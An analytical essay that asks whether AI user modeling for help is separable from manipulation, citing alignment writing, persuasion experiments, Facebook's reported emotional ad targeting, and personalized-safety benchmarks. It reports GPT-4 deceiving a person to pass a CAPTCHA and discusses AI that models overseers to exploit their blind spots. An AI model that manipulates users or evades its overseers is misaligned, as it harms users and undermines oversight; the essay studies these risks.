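# Can modeling users to help them be separated from modeling them to manipulate them? Three objections tested on cases

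## The inseparability claim and three objections to it

A user model is whatever a computer system represents about the person it serves. It may contain only the text of a request, or it may also include beliefs, feelings and habits that the system has inferred. Mental-state modeling, which psychologists call theory of mind, is attributing beliefs, desires, intentions or emotions to someone to explain or predict what they do. Some AI safety researchers think that a system able to model people well enough to help them is, for that reason, close to one that can manipulate them. The inseparability claim, the strongest form of this worry, is that nobody can have user modeling good enough for help without also having user modeling good enough for manipulation.

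A request for help with taxes shows why someone might believe this. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, imagines a user asking a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for help filing a tax return. The user may want to find an adviser, fill in the form alone, or learn how filing works, and a model that infers which will give a better answer than one that guesses. It can also simplify its explanation if it detects confusion, and soften its tone if it detects distress. But a deceiver also needs to be sensitive to what users believe and could come to believe. Street's example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model that convinced a human it was a person with a visual impairment to get them to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out). In the tax case, an assistant that infers that a user dreads the tax office and does not understand deductions could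 use that inference equally well to explain deductions or to sell the user a filing service they do not need.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) states the claim most bluntly: "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." "Design space" means the range of possible systems, arranged by how similar their designs are. Kumar and Garrabrant were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. They argue that the people who build the first AGI may end up with something slightly different from what they intended, because of a bug or confusion about what they were doing, so they should want every nearby design to be safe too. Some designs close to a system with a good psychological model of people are dangerous, because such a system can already work out which mistakes its overseers tend to make and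 which loopholes they would miss. Kumar and Garrabrant assert this closeness without measuring it, and they describe their arguments as less than decisive.

Nguyen (2025) lists several risks in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*. Models might extract private beliefs and tendencies from innocuous conversations, which would aid personalized scams. They might also deceive people in more targeted ways, or win unearned trust and attachment. Nguyen also lists exploitation, runaway conflict and secret collusion among AI systems that interact with one another. The survey names techniques that aim to reduce the risks while keeping the useful abilities, such as making a model unlearn selected knowledge or altering its internal activity as it runs. Anyone who expects those techniques to work must expect help and harm to be separable somewhere inside the model. One can therefore accept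 all the risks Nguyen lists and still reject the inseparability claim.

### Three versions of the claim

These writers do not all mean the same thing, and the differences decide what could refute them.

In the same-facts version, help and manipulation use the same information about a person. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum come close to this in *Online Manipulation* (2019) when they argue that the information people reveal, deliberately or not, about their interests, moods and habits gives a would-be manipulator everything they need. In the same-skill version, working out what is in someone's mind and foreseeing how a message will change it is one skill, whatever the purpose. Street mostly argues this way. Kumar and Garrabrant hold the small-change version, in which a bug or a slight shift in goals turns a helper into a manipulator.

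Each can hold while the other two fail. For example, a simple debt-relief calculator asks for income, debts and payment dates and returns the relief schemes for which the person qualifies. A predatory lender would want exactly the same facts but would need different skills, because the calculator applies eligibility rules while the lender has to find a pitch that works on frightened people. A bug in the calculator would produce a wrong answer rather than a pitch.

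A grief counselor and a swindler who are equally good at drawing people out share only that skill. The counselor asks about the dead husband, while the swindler asks about the savings account. A small slip would not turn the counselor into a swindler, because training, conscience and a professional body all prevent that.

The small-change version can also be true on its own, though the case is more contrived. Suppose a company runs two programs behind one chat window. One is a help desk that sees only the user's tax papers. The other is a sales program with its own profile of each customer's weak spots and its own method of writing pitches. A single setting decides which one answers, so one wrong digit would replace a helper with a manipulator, even though the two programs share neither facts nor skill. The company could remove this danger by changing how the programs are connected.

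So a finding that advisers and advertisers buy the same data supports the same-facts version and leaves the other two where they were.

### What counts as manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a shorter article by the same three authors, defines manipulation in a way that suits the claim well, as covert influence that exploits a person's decision-making vulnerabilities. Influence is covert when the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware. The vulnerabilities include biases that nearly everyone shares, such as sensitivity to how a choice is framed, and one person's particular fears, hopes or money troubles. Persuasion differs from manipulation because it offers reasons the person can weigh, and coercion differs because it openly removes the acceptable alternatives. Deception is one kind of manipulation. The article also requires the influence to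 be intentional, which is easier to say of a company than of a program. Without that requirement, the definition also covers software that has come to exploit people without anyone planning it.

Some philosophers reject this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are obvious to the target but are still commonly called manipulation, so some writers define at least part of manipulation as pressure short of coercion. Michael Klenk requires only that the influencer disregard whether the method shows the target any reason to comply, so manipulation need not involve secrecy or a weakness. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen deny that any fixed set of conditions covers all the cases. The choice of account matters for the inseparability claim because, on Klenk's, a system could manipulate people while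 knowing very little about them.

### Needs and weaknesses

The natural reply to the same-facts version is that a helper and a manipulator look for different things in a person.

1. To help someone, a system needs a model of their needs, meaning what they lack whose supply would serve their own interests.
2. To manipulate someone, a system needs a model of their weaknesses, meaning the traits and circumstances that make them easier to harm or to steer against those interests.
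3. A system can represent a person's needs without representing their weaknesses.
4. So user modeling can be good enough for help without being good enough for manipulation.

If this is right, it also somewhat weakens the small-change version. A helper whose goals had gone wrong would know nothing about its user's weaknesses and would have to learn them before it could do much to manipulate them. The same-skill version is unaffected, since a system that can infer needs can presumably infer weaknesses once it looks for them.

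The doubtful step is the claim that a system can represent needs alone. Whether a fact about a user counts as a need or a weakness depends on what someone might do with it, so the same fact can be both. A user who cannot follow a tax form needs an explanation, but the same confusion would make it easy for an overpriced service to sell to them. Some help also consists of correcting a weakness. Nudges are small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything, and Susser and colleagues distinguish those that exploit vulnerabilities from those that try to rectify them. In their view, a nutrition label encourages shoppers to slow down and decide with better information. Whoever designs a nudge to counter a bias has to know about the bias. But the label's designer needs to know only how shoppers behave in general, so needs and weaknesses can overlap in a population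 without the designer having information about any particular person.

A fair test would remove the facts a manipulator would most want from a user model and measure how much worse the help becomes. The objection is stronger if the help hardly suffers, and weaker if the best advice for a person depends on the same fact that best predicts how to exploit them.

### A rough model is enough

The shallow-model objection grants that detailed knowledge of a mind is dangerous and denies that helpers usually require it.

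1. Most help requires only a shallow user model, one limited to the request, observed behavior or a few coarse categories.
2. Effective manipulation requires a detailed account of the person's mind.
3. So a system can provide most help without the user model that manipulation requires.

It mainly challenges the same-skill version of the claim. If helping users seldom requires modeling their mental states, developers can build helpful systems that are poor at such modeling. The word "most" allows for exceptions, which might include therapy or tutoring.

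Evidence from programming gives less support than one might expect to the idea that rough user models suffice. *ToM-SWE* (2025) pairs a coding agent, a program that plans and edits software by itself, with a second agent that only models the user. The second agent infers goals, constraints and preferences from the user's instructions and earlier sessions, remembers them, and passes suggestions to the first. On a test with a simulated user and a record of past sessions, the pair succeeded at 59.7 percent of tasks, against 18.1 percent for OpenHands, a leading coding agent without such a partner. In a three-week trial, professional developers found the system useful 86 percent of the time. Because the test provides past sessions, it favors an agent that uses them, so the result is little evidence about requests that are complete in themselves. The information the second agent stores, such as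 how someone likes their code tested, also goes beyond a shallow user model but would be of little use to a manipulator.

The premise about manipulation is more doubtful. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a persuader tries to make a target choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to reveal. Two particular facts will win the target over, but a target that learns everything will choose a proposal the persuader does not want, so the persuader has to withhold something. This is closer to manipulation than experiments in which one side simply argues its case. In half the games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other half it had to ask.

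At first, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its choice only when relevant facts gave it reason to. OpenAI's model o3 won 65 percent of the games in which it could see the bot's knowledge and values. It won 6 percent of the games in which it had to discover them, where the researchers put the chance rate at 10 percent. Human persuaders won 22 percent of the first kind of game and 29 percent of the second. In the second kind, they asked more questions than o3 and revealed fewer than half as many facts.

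People then replaced the bot as targets and played characters with assigned values. In games where the persuader had to find out what the target knew and wanted, o3 won 51 percent and human persuaders won 34 percent. A model that had shown no ability to work out a target's mental states and plan around them could still persuade people, perhaps through rhetoric. Moore and colleagues got a similar result in a third experiment, which measured changes in people's real beliefs. Those percentages come from only 43 and 44 games, respectively, and o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when the persuader could see the target's mental states. People may also have revealed things the bot did not, which would have given o3 more information than the comparison suggests.

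The version of o3 in these games dates from April 2025, and newer models plan better. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) reports that the most recent ones can complete many tasks that require them to give someone a belief by acting rather than by arguing. For instance, an assistant might put up-to-date flight data where a user will see that a friend's plane is running late. The models did better when the belief was true than when it was false. This partly supports the same-skill version, because one kind of planning serves both informing and deceiving, though it serves informing better. The gap might reflect the difficulty of the tasks or training against deceit.

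Studies of people also point to a loose connection. *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad* reviews research on how well people with three troublesome personality traits understand what others feel. Narcissism tended to go with somewhat better understanding. Machiavellianism, the cold and calculating trait one would most associate with manipulation, went with worse understanding in about 80 percent of the findings, and psychopathy in about 90 percent. *Cold hearts and dark minds* likewise describes consistent deficits in Machiavellian people. However, these traits reflect a readiness to exploit others rather than success at it, so people who understand others poorly may still manipulate often, but do it badly.

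*Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood* cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies in which children with more advanced theory of mind were more likely to act for others' benefit. The most telling evidence on the same-skill version is a small result in *The Heart in the Mind*. Children with conduct disorders did worse than other children at taking someone's emotional perspective, but the two groups did not differ on a deception task. If this result holds up, sympathetic understanding and deceit depend on partly separate abilities.

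The shallow-model objection still fails. If a system can manipulate people with only a thin user model, keeping the model thin is a weak safeguard. The inseparability claim would then be true, but only trivially, because nearly any user model good enough for help would also be good enough for some manipulation, and the modeling would not be what made the system dangerous.

### Every capability can be misused

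The dual-use objection accepts the connection between help and manipulation and asks why anyone should find it remarkable.

1. Every capability that serves beneficial ends can serve harmful ones too.
2. The usual and sensible response is to control how people use a capability, not to do without it.
3. User modeling is related to manipulation as other capabilities are related to their misuses.
4. So the connection gives no special reason to hold back from modeling users.

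Someone can accept that the facts and the skill are shared and still raise this objection, which is to the small-change version or to the alarm it causes. One critic of Kumar and Garrabrant observed that nobody would stop a police analyst from predicting which crimes will go unsolved because a program that does this is close to one that plans the perfect crime.

The objection that user modeling is like other capabilities would be stronger if turning a helpful user model to manipulation took as much extra work, and left as many traces, as turning a chemistry program to poisons. Kumar and Garrabrant give a reason to expect a difference. A system that models people may be modeling those who would have to catch it, whereas a poison does not make the inspector a worse judge of poisons. They argue on similar grounds that human approval is weaker evidence of good work when the system knows what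 humans approve of. Their reply applies only where the system knows something about its overseers. A tutoring system that records one pupil's trouble with fractions learns nothing about the engineers who inspect it, unless what it learned from the pupil holds for people generally.

### What an overseer can tell apart

Garrabrant returned to the subject in 2021, in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. By then he had a different account of what "close" means. He still thought that a system which models people is more likely to slide into manipulating them. But he now put more weight on whether someone inspecting the system could tell which of the two it was doing. With twenty years of work, he suggested, researchers might learn to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system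 that models people in order to manipulate them from one that does so legitimately. It would be better, then, to draw the line at modeling people at all, where an inspector could see it, and to look for ways of using AI that does science and engineering and knows nothing about human beings. (A related proposal would deny an AI only detailed models of minds.)

Shah agreed with much of this. He accepted that oversight becomes harder as a system's legitimate work comes to resemble manipulation, and he favored steering AI toward physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. But he disagreed about what a developer would lose by keeping all knowledge of people out of a system. One promising way to make AI safe is for people to judge how a system reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves, and a system supervised this way will learn about its supervisors while satisfying them.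 Shah said he had not appreciated this before the conversation. A developer who excludes all knowledge of people therefore also gives up human oversight of the system's reasoning and has to judge by results alone.

Shah also did not expect a system far more capable than people to stay ignorant of them. Such a system might seek resources, which would give it reason to learn about the outside world, and it could quickly learn about the humans there. He estimated offhand that plans that keep human oversight were more than a hundred times more likely to work. Garrabrant did not insist that his own approach was safer. He thought the two approaches carried different kinds of risk, was satisfied with neither, and wanted more work on the one safety researchers were neglecting.

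On Garrabrant's revised account, the small-change version depends on what inspection can reveal. If researchers built tools that could detect manipulation inside a system with a rich model of its user, the case for building systems that don't model people would become much weaker, even if the helpful system and the manipulative one differed by a single line of code.

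## Facts about vulnerable people, used to advertise and to advise

If helpers and manipulators look for different things in a person, the difference should show up where both have had the same kind of information. Advertising and personal advice make a fair comparison because both reach people who feel bad about themselves, are ill or owe money, and there is some record of which facts about those people proved useful.

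### Teenagers who "need a confidence boost"

In 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked 23-page Facebook document. Dixit's *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers* says Facebook staff wrote that the company could use what young people posted and whom they interacted with to work out when they felt "stressed", "defeated", "useless" or a "failure". Advertisers could then reach users as young as 14 who felt "worthless" or "insecure", at moments when they "need a confidence boost". The document covered Australia and New Zealand. RNZ's *What's on your mind?* (2017) put the numbers at 1.9 million high-school users, with an average age of 16, and 4.5 million older students and young workers. The document was labelled "Confidential: Internal Only", but Business Insider reported that one of Australia's top four banks had received it.

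Facebook called the story misleading and wrote in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". According to the company, an Australian researcher had used anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and nobody had used the analysis to target ads. Facebook admitted that the research had skipped the company's usual review.

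Even if all of that is true, an advertiser could have learned from the document. It described Monday to Thursday as the time for "building confidence" and the weekend as the time for "broadcasting achievements", so a company selling to insecure teenagers could schedule its ads to match without knowing anything about any individual teenager.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy until 2017, made a much stronger allegation under oath to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She testified that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and that it passed this on to advertisers (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Advertisers understand, she said, that people who don't feel good about themselves are more likely to buy something, so when a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, that was a good time to try to sell her a beauty product. She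 later added in written answers that the company inferred emotional states from posts (including deleted ones), photos and private conversations, and supplemented them with financial and health data from brokers (Wynn-Williams, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*).

Meta, Facebook's parent company, dismissed her testimony as "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and pointed back to its 2017 statement, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*. A week after the hearing, Grassley (2025), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that this statement "appears misleading". He cited messages in which Joel Kaplan, then a Facebook vice president, asked whether the company really couldn't confirm that it did not target "on the basis of insecurity or how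 someone is feeling". The deputy chief privacy officer replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." The messages suggest that senior staff could not rule out that Facebook aimed ads at insecure teenagers, but they do not prove that it did.

In July 2021 Facebook announced that advertisers could target teenagers only by age, location and gender. *Senator Markey and Reps Trahan, Castor Press Facebook* later cited research indicating that Facebook's own machine learning system still used personal data, such as browsing history, to choose ads for under-18s. If girls who have just deleted a selfie tend to click on beauty ads, such a system could learn to show them beauty ads at that moment without needing a category called "insecure".

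The needs-and-weaknesses objection depends less on whether Facebook did any of this than on how people describe the teenager. The document describes a girl who feels worthless as needing a boost, while Wynn-Williams's account describes her as easy to sell to. Both descriptions can be true. The girl would benefit from feeling less worthless, so she does have a need, even if a face cream is unlikely to meet it. A school counselor who noticed the same state would also call it a need but would respond differently.

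The advertiser uses one fact that the counselor doesn't, which is that people buy more when they feel low. But that is a fact about people in general, and according to Wynn-Williams, advertisers already know it. The counselor's notes and the advertiser's profile could contain the same facts about this girl. So for this one emotional state, the same-facts version of the inseparability claim looks right.

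A defender of the objection might answer that a helper doesn't need to detect anything, because people who want help will say what is wrong. Research on advice gives some evidence about whether they say enough.

### Advice that is safe for most people

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested whether chatbots' advice is safe for the particular person who receives it. They wrote 48 general questions about health and money, modeled on Reddit posts, such as how to decide between paying off debt and investing. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered them with no information about who was asking.

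People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advising then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, filling in 14 fields for each, including age, income, debt, family situation and health. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made one another worse. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, rated how likely and severe the harm from each answer would be and whether the answer contained adequate warnings. It combined these ratings into a safety score from 1 to 7. It scored every answer twice, once without the client's profile and once with it.

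| Topic and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

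For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") instead of about 5 ("safe"). One of these clients is a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan, and the answer recommended eating less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist every two weeks. Those habits are reasonable for most people but could bring on a relapse for her. The advice to see a professional about any history of disordered eating came at the very end.

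The other worked example is less convincing. A delivery driver with no savings and $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues fault the answer for suggesting a savings account, which would earn less interest than he pays on his debt. But the answer suggested the account only as a place to keep the money while he decided, and its next step was to pay off high-interest debt.

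In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to the question itself. They chose the facts using one of two rankings of the 14 fields. Professionals ranked the fields by how much they mattered for safe advice, and regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The two rankings mostly agreed on the top five, and the choice between them made no significant difference. With five facts, the gap between the two scores for highly vulnerable clients shrank from about 1.8 points to 0.8 in finance, and from a little over 2 points to about 1.4 in health. So people would volunteer much of what matters, but apparently not all of it.

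The scoring may partly explain that remaining gap. The judge's instructions allowed it to score highly vulnerable users one point lower than the scoring rules implied, and users of low vulnerability one point higher. A one-point adjustment cannot explain a two-point fall, but it could explain most of the gap that remained after five facts, especially in finance. No experts checked the judge's scores either, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size.

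Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found a similar pattern among real people. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. An automated judge using Kempermann and colleagues' rubric rated about a fifth of these as high-risk. When they gave the judge a profile drawn from each user's earlier conversations, including chronic illnesses, state of mind and finances, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had looked safe turned out to be unsafe for the person asking. Fitness advice, which had seemed among the safest kinds, became one of the riskiest. These users had already told ChatGPT what it would have needed to know, but in earlier conversations.

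Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, gave the user's background to the adviser as well as to the judge. They built PENGUIN, a set of 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive areas of life, with and without the user's background. Across six models, safety scores were 43.2 percent higher with the background. Some facts helped much more than others, so they also built RAISE, an agent that chooses which facts to ask for before it answers. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised safety scores by up to 31.6 percent. Such a large gain from so few questions supports the shallow-model objection, at least for advice.

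A language model did most of the judging here too, as it did in a follow-up with photographs, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In one example from the follow-up, a user who may have a nut allergy sends a photo of baklava, a pastry full of nuts. The eight models tested answered at once in 86 to 99 percent of cases instead of asking for more information. Without the user's background, none scored above 2.6 out of 5 for safety, and all did substantially better with it. However, one of the five things the judge scored was whether the advice suited the user. A model without the user's background can hardly do well on that, so part of the improvement came from the scoring.

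### When a sad story becomes an excuse

The questions in these studies were innocent, but when a request is harmful, knowing about the user can make a model less careful. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five models memories of ordinary conversations with ten invented people about their work, hobbies and worries, then sent the models requests they ought to refuse. In this test, PS-Bench, models complied 15.8 to 243.7 percent more often with the memories than without them, depending on the model and on the software that stored the memories. The smallest increase was GPT-4o-mini's, from 23 to 27 percent of requests, and the largest was DeepSeek-V3.2's, from 9 to 31 percent.

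Compliance rose mainly when the memories were related to the request. When the researchers added conversations about one theme, such as money trouble or depression, GPT-4o complied more often with harmful requests related to that theme, and about as often as before, or less, with others. When they reworded the requests to fit each person's life, the increase was largest for a woman who had lost family and close friends and relied on the assistant emotionally, and smallest for a man who talked mostly about his daily routine. Guo and colleagues think the memories supply an innocent-looking reason for the request. They found that, inside one small model, harmful requests looked more like harmless ones when memories accompanied them.

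None of this is manipulation, since the user asks for the harmful thing and the model provides it. But it is evidence against any simple rule that advisers become safer as they learn more. A model that knows someone is depressed may give them better advice on coping with loneliness and also be more likely to answer a request related to self-harm.

Guo and colleagues tried a remedy that kept every memory. Before the model answered, the system picked out memories that might seem to justify the request and added a reminder not to treat them as a justification. This cut compliance by about 27 percent on average. With two of the three memory systems tested, GPT-4o-mini became more careful than it had been with no memories and remained about as good at using memories for ordinary questions. With the third, it became much worse at ordinary questions. So designers can at least sometimes keep a sensitive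 fact in a user model and change what the system does with it.

A much less detailed user model had the opposite effect in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026). Yildirim gave AI agents 176 tasks in harmful and harmless versions, sometimes with a short biography describing the user's job and hobbies, and sometimes with that biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The biography generally made the agents complete fewer harmful tasks, and the added sentence often reduced the number a little further, though not reliably. But the agents also did worse on harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's average score on those fell from 59.5 percent with no information about the user to 50.7 percent with the biography and 44.6 percent with the mental health condition added. Mentioning the condition made the agents less helpful and only slightly safer,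 even though it was irrelevant to most of the tasks.

### Debt and illness, gullibility and impulsiveness

The best defense of the needs-and-weaknesses objection distinguishes two kinds of weakness. Weaknesses of circumstance, such as debt, illness or a nut allergy, make bad advice more harmful to the person who follows it, while weaknesses of decision-making, such as gullibility and impulsiveness, make it easier to get someone to follow bad advice. On Susser and colleagues' definition, manipulation exploits weaknesses of decision-making, whereas a safe adviser may need to know only about circumstances. A defender of the objection could then drop the claim that helpers need to know nothing about weaknesses and still keep the two user models apart.

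Research on advice supports this reply. None of the 14 fields in Kempermann and colleagues' profiles measures how gullible or impulsive someone is, yet five of those fields were enough to make the models' advice noticeably safer. For every financial topic, the professionals ranked income, debt and savings among the three or four most important facts. These experiments come close to the test of withholding what a manipulator most wants, but they cover only the effect on advice. Nobody gave the same profiles to a model selling something harmful and measured how much more it sold.

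I expect the result to depend on which fact is modeled. Knowing about someone's nut allergy is vital for recommending lunch but nearly useless for changing their mind. Debt is less clear-cut, because the same information helps an adviser judge what a client can afford to lose and helps a predatory lender find people desperate enough to accept bad terms. The European Union's AI Act, like Susser and colleagues, treats a person's economic situation as a possible source of vulnerability.

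The distinction doesn't hold for moods. Feeling worthless is a circumstance that calls for care from anyone giving advice, but it also changes how a person decides. The girl recovering from anorexia, who could easily be the girl who deletes a selfie, is an example. Her profile lists "fragile mental health" under health and, under technical literacy, stress about her body that gets worse when she is online. An adviser needs to know this to avoid telling her to weigh herself every week. A company selling diet pills would find it more useful than her age or her mother's credit card debt.

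Some people also want help with the same weakness a manipulator would use. Kempermann and colleagues' topics included drinking, gambling and other risky habits, and the professionals barely agreed on which of the 14 fields mattered for these. Their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 for managing debt. One possible reason is that the form had no field for how the person behaves when tempted, which matters most. An adviser helping a gambler stop has to learn this by asking or by inferring it from the gambler's past bets.

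## Learning what people want from choices that contain mistakes

Reward inference means inferring what a person wants from their choices, such as what a gambler wants from their past bets. The result is a reward function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the person wants more. Machine learning researchers usually call the method inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for the behavior that earns the most reward. People reason like this every day. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) give the example of a coworker who walks three blocks to a fancy café when the office has a free coffee machine, which suggests that good coffee is probably worth the walk to them.

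The same reasoning goes wrong with a gambler who bets every night and wishes they could stop, because it implies that they love betting. To infer what the gambler wants, a system must also assume or estimate how their choices depart from it. The strongest formal reply to the needs-and-weaknesses objection is therefore that a system can't infer people's needs from their behavior without also modeling their weaknesses.

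Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that most methods for learning preferences assume people choose nearly the best option. Usually, they assume that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the person, so mistakes are random and large ones are rarer than small ones. But people's mistakes are often systematic. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A system that assumes random errors cannot tell that the student misjudged the time. If the system blames the wrong bias, such as a taste for immediate pleasure, it may conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

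### Any want fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, the procedure that turns wants into actions. Together these produce a policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. Even an observer who knows π perfectly can't recover *p* and *R* from it alone, because every possible reward function produces π when paired with a planner that outputs π whatever the person wants. So a complete record of the gambler's life would fit someone who loves betting, someone who hates it and someone who wants nothing.

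Researchers already knew that reward inference was ambiguous. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because many settings of a model's parameters can yield the same behavior. Some of the familiar ambiguities, such as not knowing the scale of the rewards, are harmless. An observer can resolve others by watching a rational person in more environments, but more watching does not resolve this one.

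Scientists faced with many explanations usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write out the planner and the reward function, and they find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- The person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing.
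- The person wants the opposite of whatever they do and fails every time.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behavior. A sensible explanation needs extra detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this point but don't prove it. They show more firmly that reversing both the wants and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and the program about as short, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish someone who pursues what they want from someone who wants the opposite and chooses badly.

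In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his cards are better. Anyone who knew Alice could soon tell which, but only by relying on assumptions about what people tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and show that observation alone cannot supply them. People seem to share many of these assumptions, which would explain why they often agree about what someone else wants.

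The theorem supports the inseparability claim less than it seems to. It proves that a system needs some assumption about mistakes, but that assumption can be "people mostly do what is good for them", which contains no information about anyone's weaknesses. The inseparability claim holds only if good help requires knowing how a particular person makes mistakes.

### The person who skips the gym

Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now, so that a person's choices depart from their own earlier plans. It can lead people with different preferences to make the same choice. Suppose exercise takes 6 units of effort now and brings a benefit of 10 later. A person who counts everything in the future at half its value computes −6 + 5 = −1 and skips it. An unbiased person for whom the benefit is only 5 also skips it, but exercise would leave the first person better off by 4 and the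 second worse off by 1.

| Choice | Biased person, benefit 10 | Unbiased person, benefit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise today | −6 + 5 = −1: skips | −6 + 5 = −1: skips |
| Sign up the day before | 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = 2: signs up | −6 + 5 = −1: declines |
| Take an offer worth 3 now that costs 5 later | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5: accepts | 3 − 5 = −2: refuses |

A helper who learns that the first person gives later amounts half weight can work out that they would benefit from exercise. A seller can use the same number to design an offer that harms them. An offer worth 3 now that costs 5 later is a loss of 2, but the biased person sees a gain of 0.5 and accepts. More generally, someone who multiplies later amounts by *b* will accept an offer worth *g* now if its later cost is below *g*/*b*, and the offer harms them if that cost is above *g*. When *g* is 3, the seller can charge up to 6 if *b* is 0.5, or up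 to 3.75 if *b* is 0.8. A more accurate estimate of *b* lets the seller charge closer to the limit without exceeding it.

This also supports the small-change version of the claim. The helper and the seller both predict what the person will choose and compare it with what the person wants, and only the goal of the calculation differs. Armstrong and Mindermann define manipulation as putting someone in a situation where their way of deciding serves their own wants badly. This definition is too broad, since it also counts failing to make a person perfectly rational. They accept that it leaves out self-determination, and they conclude from it that a robot that served an irrational person's wants as well as possible would take control away from that person.

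Knowing the bias may not be enough for a helper, either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a value of −1, exercising −16 and the benefit that follows 30. The person divides the value of anything one step away by two and anything two steps away by three. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so they join. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly any setting of this kind, even a system with an exact model of how someone discounts the future and unlimited observations of their behavior cannot determine with certainty what they would do without the bias.

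Adding a third person to the simpler example shows why. This person also halves the value of future benefits, but for them exercise has an immediate value of −1 and no benefit. They also compute −1 and correctly skip the gym.

### Estimating wants and biases together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer a person's preferences and the causes of their mistakes together. Their program considers many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how steeply they discount the future and whether they foresee their own temptations. It then calculates how likely each would be to act as the observed person did, and gives more weight to those more likely to do so.

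In one case, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a donut shop on the way. If she preferred donuts, she would have gone to another branch of the shop nearer her starting point. So unless her choices are very random, she probably slightly prefers the café and did not foresee the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

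In another case, someone chooses donuts on two days out of three, and on the third takes the long way round to the café. A program that ignored present bias would conclude that they prefer donuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59 percent probability that they prefer the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54 percent agreed that the person prefers the café, which is too close to an even split to show much. People who had no background about the person also offered explanations other than temptation, such as not knowing that a nearer shop was open.

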